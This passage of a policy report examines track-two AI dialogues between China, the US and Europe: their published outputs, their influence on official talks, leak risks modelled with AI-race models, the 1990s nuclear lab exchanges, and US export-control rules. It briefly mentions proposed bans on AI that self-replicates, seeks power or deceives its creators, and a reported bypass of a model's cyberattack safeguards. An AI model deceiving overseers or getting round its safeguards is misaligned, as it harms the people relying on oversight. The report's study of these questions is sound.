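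The same is true of terms that the group considered but did not define. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the two sides put forward 20 terms about AI risks and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings added nine terms to its glossary the next month but did not explain what had happened to the other 11. The experts may have run out of time, or the terms may have been too sensitive.

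In the glossary, Brookings thanks "the U.S. experts" without naming them. CISS named 17 members of the Chinese team in its interim report, including two retired senior colonels, and added that there were "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". This resembles the partial list that Guest and colleagues suggested the year before.

The consensus agreements are more useful to an official who wants something to act on. Because the National Committee and its Chinese partner publish one after each round, readers can also follow an idea from year to year. In October 2024 the delegates proposed a "zero option" under which neither country would plant malware in the other's critical digital infrastructure. Citing the history of nuclear negotiations, they argued that a complete ban is easier to verify than a partial one. A year later they recommended a ban on cyberattacks against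 critical infrastructure, now including AI data centres. They also called for leading AI companies and safety experts to discuss how humans might lose control of AI.

These agreements also record some disagreements. In 2024 the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations listed each delegation's complaints separately. The Chinese delegates objected to US limits on chip exports, and the American delegates objected to China's restrictions on foreign software and cloud companies. In 2025 the delegates noted that the two countries use the word "safety" differently, partly because one Chinese word means both safety and security. But readers cannot tell which delegate proposed a recommendation, who opposed it, or what the group rejected.

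Of the four, only the signed statements include individual endorsements by named people, some of whom work for frontier developers. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the Venice statement of September 2024, and Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing statement six months earlier. A policymaker can check the Beijing statement and its list of signatories to see whether a senior person at a Chinese company supports a ban on AI that copies itself without human approval.

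A group that wants signatures probably has to remove anything that an important member refuses to sign, which may be why some of the language is so broad. The Venice signatories called AI safety a "global public good", which commits nobody to much, but they also proposed specific measures, such as international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies. The signatories of the bolder Beijing statement wanted to prohibit the development of AI systems that can seek power or deceive their creators. Neither statement's list of signatories identifies anyone who attended but declined to sign.

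The China–Europe summary protects its participants best and is the least informative. Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) reports that the experts agreed on two "core points": that the risks were urgent and that the dialogue should continue. It mentions disagreements but does not identify them. It also recommends that armed forces "appropriately slow down" AI-assisted decisions, but does not specify which decisions or by how much, so almost anyone could accept the recommendation. After four meetings, the participants must have learned more than this about each other's views, and officials in Beijing and European capitals may have received a fuller account in private.

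Another document shows how much detail a group's discussions can lose before publication. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, summarises a white paper by American, Chinese, Indian and European experts. The white paper is probably the work of the Thailand group, since its subject and timing match what participants told DefenseScoop. The former senior official had wanted to know how one country could trust another to find the cause of a weapons accident and keep the weapon out of use until it was fixed. The white paper recommends only that governments and international agencies "should consider establishing standards" for investigating serious incidents and correcting their causes, and does not mention the experts' concern about whether either country would believe the other's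 investigation.

Some of this vagueness is needed for people to depart from their governments' positions. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue published a draft *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems* after two years of talks among Chinese, American and other experts. According to the document, the purpose was "to break away from public positions" and see whether a "discreet process" could find common ground. If the centre had reported who departed from which position, some of the experts might have had to return to their governments' positions.

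### Did track-two talks put AI on the Biden–Xi agenda?

The best-known claim about the influence of these dialogues came from the anonymous participant in the Thailand meeting, who thought AI would probably not have been on the agenda of the November 2023 summit without them. The participant argued that, because AI was so complicated, somebody first had to make officials on both sides comfortable enough to recommend the topic to their leaders.

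Other people involved have made weaker claims. In their April 2024 commentary, the organisers of the Brookings–CISS dialogue wrote that they had worked discreetly in part to "help lay a path" for official talks. They mentioned the summit in the next sentence but did not claim to have caused it. In its interim report that month, CISS welcomed the leaders' decision without taking credit for it. A commentator on the website China-US Focus wrote in 2024 that the unofficial dialogues had laid "an important foundation" for the official one.

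Some evidence supports the claim. Unofficial talks on AI had begun four or five years before the summit, and former officials in them could talk to people who were still in government. The explanation is also plausible, because an official is unlikely to recommend a subject to a president without being able to explain it. The leaders also arrived with a plan. Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* (2023) reported it before they met, citing unnamed sources, and China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) describes "months of preparations" by representatives of the two countries. But the officials who made those preparations might have chosen AI without the unofficial talks.

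The two governments had plenty of reasons to choose AI as a topic for talks. Biden told reporters after the summit that "every major leader" he met wanted to talk about the effects of AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023). His administration had just issued a major executive order on AI, and since February it had persuaded 45 other countries to endorse its declaration on the military use of AI. China had announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative in October. Both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration at an AI safety summit in Britain two weeks before Biden and Xi met. Dong recalled that by September 2023, AI had become a "buzz word" in international security discussions. AI might have needed unofficial experts to promote it as a topic in 2019, but by late 2023 many others were doing so.

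The American and Chinese readouts of the summit are too general for anyone to trace their language to a particular dialogue. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the American readout mentioned the need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems", while the Chinese one listed AI as one of several subjects for cooperation, along with counter-narcotics.

The leaders' agreement in Lima a year later, that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, is easier to examine because the Brookings–CISS organisers had publicly reported agreeing on the same principle seven months earlier. Breaking Defense reported that the United States had made a similar commitment with Britain and France even before then, and had included it in the first version of its military AI declaration. The experts may have helped persuade Beijing, but they were not the source of Washington's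 position.

Confidentiality makes the claim about 2023 much harder to check. To test it, a historian would need to know which officials the participants briefed, when, and whether those officials then changed their recommendations. The participant who made the claim stayed anonymous and did not name the officials or the dialogues that mattered. Informal conversations, such as those over a beer, leave no minutes to consult. The officials also have little reason to help, because a government loses some deniability when it admits where it got an idea.

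Outsiders also sometimes cannot tell whether track-two participants knew more than they published. The digital economy group met in December 2023, a few weeks after the summit. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2024) published the resulting agreement the following April. In it, the group welcomed the planned talks but wrote that the details "are yet to be made public". The delegates may have known only what was in the newspapers, or their government contacts may have told them things they could not publish.

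The evidence from later official talks is mixed at best. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department as members of the US delegation that went to Geneva in May 2024. It does not list the Pentagon, which the Thailand team was briefing that same month, or the Chinese defence ministry. Pentagon officials could have passed on what they heard, but the known briefings did not go to the departments that took part in the talks.

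Experts can prepare a subject for their governments in unofficial talks, but they cannot make the governments keep meeting. The Brookings–CISS dialogue had held nine rounds by February 2024 and 14 by June 2026 (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). Yet after Geneva, the Chinese and U.S. governments went more than two years without an official dialogue on AI (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

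It is reasonable to believe that track-two talks made some officials more willing to recommend AI as a subject for the 2023 summit. The stronger claim, that AI would have been left off the agenda without them, rests on one anonymous participant's judgement. Such claims are easier to test when dialogues publish specific recommendations. In October 2025, for example, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations published a call for government talks on "interoperable evaluation and testing methods", and about a year later Bessent said that the official dialogue would include sharing testing methods. Anyone can check that the experts made the recommendation first, though this does not show that anyone in the Treasury had read it.

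## The harm that sharing sensitive information could do

Experts who compare ways of testing AI models may also reveal what those models can do or how developers built them. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) identifies two harms that could follow. One is proliferation, the spread of knowledge of how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities. (Dual-use systems have both civilian and military, or both beneficial and harmful, uses.) The other is unintended capabilities disclosure, which means revealing how capable a government's or developer's AI systems are against its wishes. A rival can use a leaked method to improve its own systems, while a leaked test result can't help it do that but can help it plan.

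### From a remark to its consequences

Suppose an engineer from an American frontier developer explains at a meeting how her company trained an unreleased model to write better code. A Chinese researcher takes the idea back to his laboratory, whose next model writes better code too. People can use that model to build websites or to attack computer networks. According to Guest and Williams, a government might fear that a rival will turn such systems into weapons or benefit from them economically.

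Guest and Williams also think proliferation could make a catastrophic accident more likely. If the laboratory catches up with the engineer's company, both may hurry and spend less on safety. And the more organisations know how to build powerful systems, the more likely it is that one of them will be careless.

This happens only if the researcher understands the method well enough to repeat it, his laboratory has the chips and staff to use it, and the idea is new to them. A few minutes' conversation may leave out most of what another engineer would need.

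The engineer can disclose a capability with a much shorter remark. She might mention only that her company has put more people on testing for network attacks. A listener could infer that the new model is good at them and tell a ministry at home. But the company may just be preparing for a new law, in which case the ministry would be reacting to a capability that doesn't exist.

Guest and Williams describe several ways a rival could use sensitive information. If a country is known to be ahead in AI-assisted cyber defence, its rivals might spend more on sophisticated attacks or prepare to compete outside computer networks. If they learn that the AI systems in its critical infrastructure are unreliable, they know what to attack. A government that is more certain of its opponent's military capabilities may also act more boldly. But if it finds that its opponent is stronger than it expected, it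 has a reason to be more careful.

A disclosure is "unintended" if the speaker's government didn't want it made. A participant may reveal a test result on purpose, perhaps to build trust, but against her government's wishes. If the government has chosen to release the result, or doesn't mind, she has done no harm of this kind. Guest and Williams add that companies may have similar worries about their employees. A company and its government can also disagree. For example, the company might want to boast about a model that the government would prefer to keep quiet.

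Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) give a longer list of risks from joint research on AI safety in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They distinguish research that advances AI everywhere from research that helps a rival catch up. They also point out that joint research could reveal secrets unrelated to AI. For example, to estimate how much damage AI-assisted attacks could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers may have to describe that infrastructure to a rival.

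### Why safety research can make systems more useful

An organiser cannot prevent proliferation simply by limiting a meeting to safety, because many safety techniques also make AI systems more useful. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a language model and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the second model rates highly.

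When a language model is trained on people's comparisons of its answers, it learns to do more of whatever they prefer. It learns to refuse if they prefer a refusal over instructions for making a poison, and to write working code if they prefer code that works. Suppose a safety researcher finds and shares a way to get the same result from half as many comparisons. Her listeners could use it to make a model safer, or to make one that is better at helping with cyberattacks.

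Guest and Williams therefore warn that sharing this kind of insight, while reducing the risk of accidents, would also help a rival build more useful systems, including offensive ones. Bucknall and colleagues give the same example and call the side effect a "capability externality". Some safety research may even make a model more capable, not just easier to direct. Guest and Williams cite work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) that seems to have helped researchers build models that can handle longer texts.

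The basic method of training AI systems with human feedback has been public since 2017, so describing it now would give nothing away. The risk comes from sharing unpublished refinements, and it varies widely between areas of safety research. Keeping a refinement secret also carries risk, because an accident with a rival's badly controlled system could do damage in other countries. Guest and Williams did not try to settle how much proliferation a government should accept in return for fewer accidents.

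### Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous

A leak that revealed only each side's progress, and not its methods, could still be dangerous if it made both sides hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies this possibility with a mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and an upper limit, *µ*. It chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

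A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The upper limit *µ* determines how much skill matters. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so if *µ* is large, cutting safety seldom changes the winner.

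Armstrong and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. They did this for teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

If two teams compete with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, and neither knows any team's capability, each chooses a safety level of *µ*/2*e* = 1, so both take every precaution. If each knows only its own capability, it chooses *c*/(1 + *e*), which is half its capability. Stronger teams are safer in this case because they can take more precautions and still compete.

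If both capabilities are public, the gap between them, *Δ*, decides the outcome. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the other team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. Winning is then worth about *s* − *Δ* to that team, and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader therefore lowers its safety to *Δ*/*e*, where the other team no longer gains by overtaking. If the gap is larger than *e*, the leader can be completely safe.

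Suppose the American team has a capability of 1.5 and the Chinese team 1.2. If each knows only its own capability, they choose safety levels of 0.75 and 0.6. The American team wins by 0.75 to 0.6, with a 25 per cent risk of disaster. If a leak reveals both capabilities to both teams, they learn that the gap is only 0.3. The American team cuts its safety level to 0.3 and still wins, but the risk rises to 70 per cent. If the Chinese team's capability had been only 0.3, the Americans would have learned from the same leak that they could choose complete safety and still win.

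| What the teams know | Risk of disaster, capabilities 1.5 and 1.2 | Risk of disaster, capabilities 1.5 and 0.3 | Average risk over all possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Both | 70% | 0% | 42% |

In this example, disclosure lowers the risk when rivals are far apart in capability and raises it when they are close, and on average it raises the risk. But the average effect depends on the parameters. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 1, the risk is 56 per cent when teams know only their own capability and 42 per cent when they know both. Armstrong and colleagues state in their abstract that danger increases the more teams know, but they acknowledge later that public information can be safer than private information when enmity and *µ* are both low.

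In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues thought this ignorance was close to reality in 2013, when nobody knew how hard it would be to build AI, but a company that sells AI models today has a fair idea of what it can do. A leak from a dialogue would therefore add knowledge of a rival's capability to what the company already knows about its own, and the race model gives no general answer on whether that makes a disaster more likely.

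Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. Research also depends on luck. In their model, a state with performance *k*₁ (its capability minus its safety level) beats one with performance *k*₂ with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)].

The number *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race, or how much a small lead raises a state's chance of winning. A state that leads by 0.3 wins 57 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 86 per cent if *m* is 6, and almost always if *m* is 20.

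When decisiveness is low, public information is safer than private information, because even close rivals gain little by cutting safety and a state that can see it is far behind has less reason to take risks. When decisiveness is high, a close race tempts both sides to abandon precautions, and public information can be more dangerous. In a simulation with strong enmity (0.9) and *µ* = 1.44, public information became more dangerous than private information at *m* = 6. The danger from disclosure does not keep growing with *m*, however. As *m* becomes very large, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues, whose formulas put the risk for these settings at about 49 per cent whether information is public or private.

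Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in new fields and high when a race is nearly over, and they suggest judging it by how sure researchers are of what they need to do. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the Americans were confident enough to forecast how long the work would take, and had become secretive. By this standard, someone who thinks that more chips and data will reliably produce better AI should worry about disclosure more than someone who thinks the next advance depends on a lucky idea.

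Both models simplify a lot. They treat each competitor as a single actor that maximises its expected utility, which Guest and Williams call a strong assumption. In a company, the safety team may argue with the sales team. The models also assume that safety always costs speed, although human feedback can make a system both safer and more useful. They assume that whatever a team learns about its rival is true, but a remark at a dialogue may be a guess or a boast. In the basic version of each model, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety matter too, the risk increased regardless of what the states knew. This version seems closer to AI, since several companies release powerful systems.

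Neither model allows the competitors to make a deal. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a country that is behind can agree not to pursue one kind of technology if the leader shares other discoveries with it, and this sometimes reduces the risk for both. But in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a moderately hostile country that is behind does not use a risky technology until it catches up with the leader, so leaked methods that help it catch up could bring the danger forward.

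Guest and Williams concluded that national security was a much sounder reason to worry about capabilities disclosure than racing was. That seems right, because a rival that discovers a weakness in a country's power grid can exploit it whatever the values of *e* and *m*.

### What a dialogue adds to conferences and papers

Guest and colleagues argued in 2023 that dialogues are unlikely to spread much technical knowledge. They pointed out that a researcher who wants to share an insight can already publish a paper or speak at a conference, and one who thinks it should stay secret, for safety or commercial reasons, will presumably keep quiet at a dialogue too. They thought participants might be especially careful in US–China meetings, because people so often describe the two countries' relationship in terms of technological competition and industrial espionage.

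The two countries already have extensive ordinary contact, which supports this argument. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries. Since 2017 China has also been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers on AI safety. A three-day meeting of 20 people, some of them retired diplomats, probably adds little to this contact.

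But the argument assumes that people decide in advance what to reveal. Guest and Williams think participants could also reveal capabilities by accident, because some subjects are hard to discuss without doing so. Colleagues who check a conference speaker's slides beforehand can't check the answers she makes up on the spot.

Guest and colleagues mention another exception in a footnote, which is that researchers may be willing to talk about work they have not yet published. If the paper comes out a month later, the listener has only learned its contents a month early, but if the company then decides not to publish it, he has learned something he could not have read anywhere.

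The argument also applies better to methods than to capabilities. A company may publish a model's test scores at release, but a participant from that company may know the scores of a model that is still six months from release. Former officials may know things about military systems that never appear in papers. The argument is therefore strongest for a meeting of academics who publish most of their work, and weakest for one that includes company engineers and people with security clearances.

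Fear of leaks can do harm even if little would leak. Guest and colleagues warn that institutions may refuse to let staff attend if they think the staff might help a rival, and recommend guidelines against sharing technical details. A company lawyer who has to approve a trip may find a written rule more reassuring than an argument that leaks are unlikely.

### When governments have disclosed things on purpose

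Governments sometimes tell their rivals about their weapons because they think it will make both sides safer. Guest and Williams note that arms control can reduce the fear of a surprise attack, and that agreements seem easier to reach when countries are able and willing to share information about the weapons concerned.

Bucknall and colleagues give several examples. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. The Open Skies Treaty let countries photograph each other's territory from unarmed aircraft, but only with approved sensors whose resolution they had agreed in advance. The United States and the Soviet Union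 also worked together on ways to verify nuclear agreements in the Joint Verification Experiment.

Secrecy can be dangerous too. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States quickly built more missiles. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, by 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. They think the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race if it had credibly revealed how few missiles it had. This is one of several cases they chose to illustrate their model, so it does not test the model, but it does show how overestimating a rival's arsenal can contribute to an arms buildup.

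An honest remark at an AI dialogue might do the same good by correcting an exaggerated estimate of what a rival can do. Guest and Williams suspect that governments lacking information tend to overestimate their rivals, because security officials plan for the worst. But an honest remark could also correct an underestimate, and the listener might then hurry. Participants may also hint at impressive secret projects that nobody in the room can check. Guest and Williams cannot say whether dialogues make overestimates more or less likely, and suggest that participants discuss after a meeting whether their impressions have become distorted.

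The historical examples support disclosure by governments more than disclosure by individuals. American officials could work out in advance what the Soviet Union would learn from the designs they shared. The countries in the Open Skies Treaty could inspect the sensors. A scientist at a track-two dialogue usually knows only part of what her country wants to protect, and has no way to prove that what she says is true. If a government thinks disclosure would help, it can authorise someone to make it, at a dialogue or elsewhere. Participants who decide on their own to disclose may be wrong, even if they mean well.

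### The nuclear laboratory exchanges and the Cox report

In the 1990s the US government ran an exchange with Chinese nuclear weapons scientists, and fears of a leak helped to end it. The exchange was an official programme, unlike a track-two dialogue, but the scientists had a similar problem because they had to discuss safety and arms control without helping each other build weapons.

Six senior Chinese nuclear officials visited the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories in February 1994. The following year the laboratories and the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which is responsible for China's nuclear weapons, agreed to work together on subjects such as protecting nuclear materials from theft and verifying a ban on nuclear tests. In July 1998 they demonstrated a system for protecting and accounting for nuclear materials at a site near Beijing, and they published a guide to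 the subject in English and Chinese. The programme was small, with the equivalent of about two full-time scientists at each American laboratory.

*The Cox Committee Report*, an assessment from Stanford University (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), describes the elaborate precautions the Americans took. A group from the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies approved every subject. Counterintelligence staff checked the Chinese visitors' backgrounds, briefed American scientists before they travelled and questioned them when they came back. American delegations brought their own interpreters and used English, even if they spoke Chinese. Chinese visitors to Livermore could not enter areas where people did classified work, except for courtesy visits to the director's office.

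Meanwhile, a House of Representatives committee under Christopher Cox was investigating whether China had acquired American missile and space technology. In October 1998 the House extended the inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. The committee's Republicans and Democrats unanimously approved the classified report that December, and a public version followed in May 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*. The committee concluded that China had stolen secret information about seven American warheads and had design information "on a par with our own".

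The committee also criticised the exchanges. It alleged that managers from the Chinese academy had visited the laboratories at least twice to "acquire information and collect intelligence" (quoted in Di Capua, 1999, *The Cox Report and the US–China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*). It also warned that visits and conferences let Chinese scientists meet their American counterparts outside official sessions, which made the Americans easier to target. Marco Di Capua, a Livermore physicist who worked on the programme, read this as a claim that the exchanges were a "pipeline" for nuclear secrets. The passages he quotes are more cautious and do not identify any secret that China obtained through the exchanges.

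According to the Los Angeles Times' *China Spying Systematic, Extensive, Panel Concludes* (1999), China did steal information about the neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill mainly with radiation, from Livermore in the late 1970s. That was long before the exchanges began. The evidence about the W-88, an advanced submarine-launched warhead, was a secret Chinese document that an agent had given to the CIA. It suggested that China had some classified information but did not show where it came from. The Arms Control Association, a non-profit in Washington, objected that the committee had no evidence that the lost W-88 information had directly influenced Chinese weapons.

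A US official told the Los Angeles Times that he could not name one case from the Clinton presidency in which investigators knew what had been stolen, who took it and where it went. Johnston and colleagues quote a review for the intelligence agencies, led by Admiral David Jeremiah, that could not determine how much China had learned from spying, scientific contacts, publications or its own research. The W-88 inquiry led the FBI to investigate Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, but the Congressional Research Service (2000) described his case as unrelated to the inquiry.

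The defenders of the exchanges had no proof either. Di Capua wrote that the discussions never came close to anything that could help China's weapons programme, but he was defending his own work. Michael May, who edited the Stanford assessment, was a former director of Livermore. The Select Committee wrote in *U.S. National Security and Military/Commercial Concerns with the People's Republic of China* (1999) that it could not publish some of its important findings, so outsiders could not judge its full case. The public evidence shows at most that China obtained some American secrets, and nobody has shown that it got them through the exchanges.

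China began to withdraw in February 1999, soon after the committee's conclusions became known. One Chinese institute told the Americans that work on verifying the test ban would have to wait. The head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry cancelled a visit to Sandia because he thought a Chinese official's presence would inflame passions further. More cancellations followed, and by December the programme had stopped. The scientists had planned to use one of their techniques for protecting nuclear materials at a Chinese fuel plant.

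The laboratories suffered in other ways. Visitors from countries that the United States considered sensitive, including China, India and Russia, now needed permission from the energy secretary. According to Physics World, several foreign-born researchers turned down jobs at Los Alamos because the new security measures worried them. More than half of the laboratory's postdoctoral researchers at the time were born abroad.

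The programme strictly controlled which subjects were discussed, but that did not address the committee's concern about what happened outside official sessions. AI dialogues have the same weakness, because their organisers encourage people to get to know each other over meals and on excursions. Guest and Williams left this risk out of their analysis, which covers only leaks that result from subjects on the agenda. An organiser can choose a harmless agenda, but has much less influence over what participants say at dinner or who writes to them after they get home.

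## Laws and employers' rules that limit what participants may say

Export controls, secrecy laws and employment contracts apply to participants at dinner as well as in formal sessions. An organiser can ask people to say less than these rules allow, but cannot release anyone from them. Legislators wrote most of the laws with blueprints, weapons and spies in mind, and it is often unclear how they apply to an expert answering a question about AI. Only a lawyer or government office that knows the facts can tell a participant with confidence whether a particular remark is allowed.

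### When talking counts as exporting

The US Export Administration Regulations mainly control goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that "technology" here means information necessary to develop or use an item that the regulations cover. A speaker can therefore export technology just by talking. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* lists "oral or written exchanges" with a foreign person, in the United States or abroad, as a way of releasing technology.

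If an American describes controlled technology to a Chinese visitor in California, US law treats the conversation as an export to China. This "deemed export" rule, quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, covers conversations with foreign persons, broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The destination is the listener's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A parallel rule on "deemed reexports" covers conversations in third countries, so the listener's nationality still matters in Switzerland or Singapore, where organisers like to meet because both countries have fairly good relations with Washington and Beijing.

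These rules are meant to prevent proliferation and do much less to prevent people from unintentionally revealing what a model can do. An engineer who says that her company's new model can break into most corporate networks has not explained how to build anything, so her remark probably does not count as "technology" under the rules. Her employer or government may still have other ways to stop her from saying it.

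The regulations also exclude two large kinds of information, the first of which is published information. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online eCFR, excludes unclassified technology once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example through libraries, open subscriptions or public websites. A conference also counts, but only if it is "generally accessible to the interested public". A dialogue for 20 invited guests is not, so a participant who describes a secret method there has not published it, even if the Chatham House Rule lets everyone repeat it afterwards.

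The other exclusion is for fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* requires that the researchers intend to publish and have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* treats work intended for publication as fundamental research even if no journal accepts it. A sponsor may check a draft to protect its patents or to remove confidential information it supplied. However, if a company decides to keep a result to itself, the result can come under the regulations from then on.

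These exclusions suit universities better than companies. A professor normally decides what to publish, but a scientist at a frontier developer may have to wait for managers to decide whether a result is too valuable to share. Until the managers decide, it is hard to say that anyone "intends" to publish it.

### A conversation in Singapore

Suppose an American researcher at a dialogue in Singapore, over coffee with a Chinese professor, describes an unpublished method for training a language model with half the usual computing power. The researcher then describes a second method, from a paper that anyone can download.

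The professor is a foreign person, and the speaker's first description of the method is an oral exchange abroad. If the method counts as technology and neither exclusion applies, the speaker has made a deemed reexport to China. The exclusion for fundamental research probably applies if she works at a university, plans to publish the method and is free to do so. It does not apply if she works for a company that has decided to keep the method secret.

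Even then she may not need a licence. The regulations usually require a licence for China only for items on their control list, and no entry covers methods for training general-purpose AI models as such. The Biden administration created an entry for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, but the next administration never enforced it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that BIS formally removed the entry on 19 November 2026.

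American participants face tighter limits when a foreign participant works for an organisation on the US Commerce Department's Entity List. Americans may not send most controlled or even ordinary technology to these organisations without a licence. The list has included Chinese universities and AI companies. In January 2025 Commerce added Zhipu AI, whose chief executive had signed the Beijing statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety ten months earlier. A further rule would extend the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) postpones it until 10 January 2027. Sharing technology with some participants' employers may therefore start to require a licence on that date.

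US export controls have already discouraged discussion at other international meetings. After the US Commerce Department put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on its Entity List in 2019, American engineers were afraid to discuss technology with Huawei's staff in the bodies that write technical standards. The department exempted some of these exchanges in 2020 and extended the exemption to other listed organisations in 2022. The exemption is for work on standards that will be published, so it would not cover a conversation about training methods. It is less clear whether a dialogue that drafts standards for testing AI could use it.

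The subject of the unpublished method matters too.

| What the researcher describes | Likely position under the export regulations |
|---|---|
| A method from a paper that anyone can download | Outside the regulations |
| Unpublished university work that she intends and is free to publish | Outside the regulations, as fundamental research |
| A secret company method for training general-purpose models | Inside the regulations, but probably no licence needed if the professor's university is not on the Entity List |
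| The same secret method, to a professor at a listed university | Licence probably needed |
| A secret method for building software that breaks into computers | Licence probably needed, unless she is reporting a security flaw or helping to respond to an attack |

The regulations do not cover the second description, so she no longer has to worry about who employs the professor or which entry on the list applies. But the exclusion protects only what is in the paper, and experts value conversations like this largely because they can ask about what was left out. If the professor asks why her team rejected a simpler approach, or which settings failed, her answer may contain unpublished technology.

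She may not know that the professor also works for a military intelligence unit. The regulations restrict Americans' "support" for such units in China even when the item involved is not controlled, and nobody has clearly established whether explaining a public paper counts as support. A vague sentence about the secret method, on the other hand, might not reveal enough to be a release. BIS wrote in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" does not necessarily release the technology inside it, as Harvard Law Review notes. But BIS was discussing inspection, and a short remark can convey a whole idea.

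A participant might reduce the risk of breaking export-control rules by showing a foreign professor a draft paper. Under the rule on published information, a manuscript counts as published when its author gives it to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or people doing fundamental research, provided the author intends to make the contents public if a journal accepts them. Signing a non-disclosure agreement can increase the risk. The University of California warns its staff that they may need a licence even for fundamental research if such an agreement covers the exchange of export-controlled information.

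If she were an expert on chips, travelling to Singapore with technical files on her laptop could require a licence, even before she met anyone from China. The rule of 19 November requires licences to export advanced computing chips, and related software and technology, to Singapore, with an exclusion for some American-owned recipients.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before it let any foreign person use its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. It followed a report that researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's guide, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not sort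 its users by nationality at short notice, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

A second letter, on 26 June, eased the controls by letting selected organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. The letter covers "deemed exports and reexports", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Commerce relaxed the remaining controls at the end of June and that Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July.

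Commerce's letters restricted access to two Anthropic models but did not forbid anyone to talk about them. The letters would not have required an Anthropic scientist to get a licence to discuss AI safety in general terms with Chinese colleagues that month. The action is also weak evidence of what the law allows, because Commerce had never before treated access to a model as an export and had for years told companies that remote use of software was not one. An Anthropic customer sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

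Harvard Law Review doubts that someone who types a question into a model and reads the reply has received the model's technology, since the user never sees its weights or code. A scientist who explains how her company trained the model does reveal some of the technology. Conversation therefore fits the definition of a release better than access to a model does, and the government did not need a new theory in June to cover conversations. It is harder to determine whether the information discussed is on the control list.

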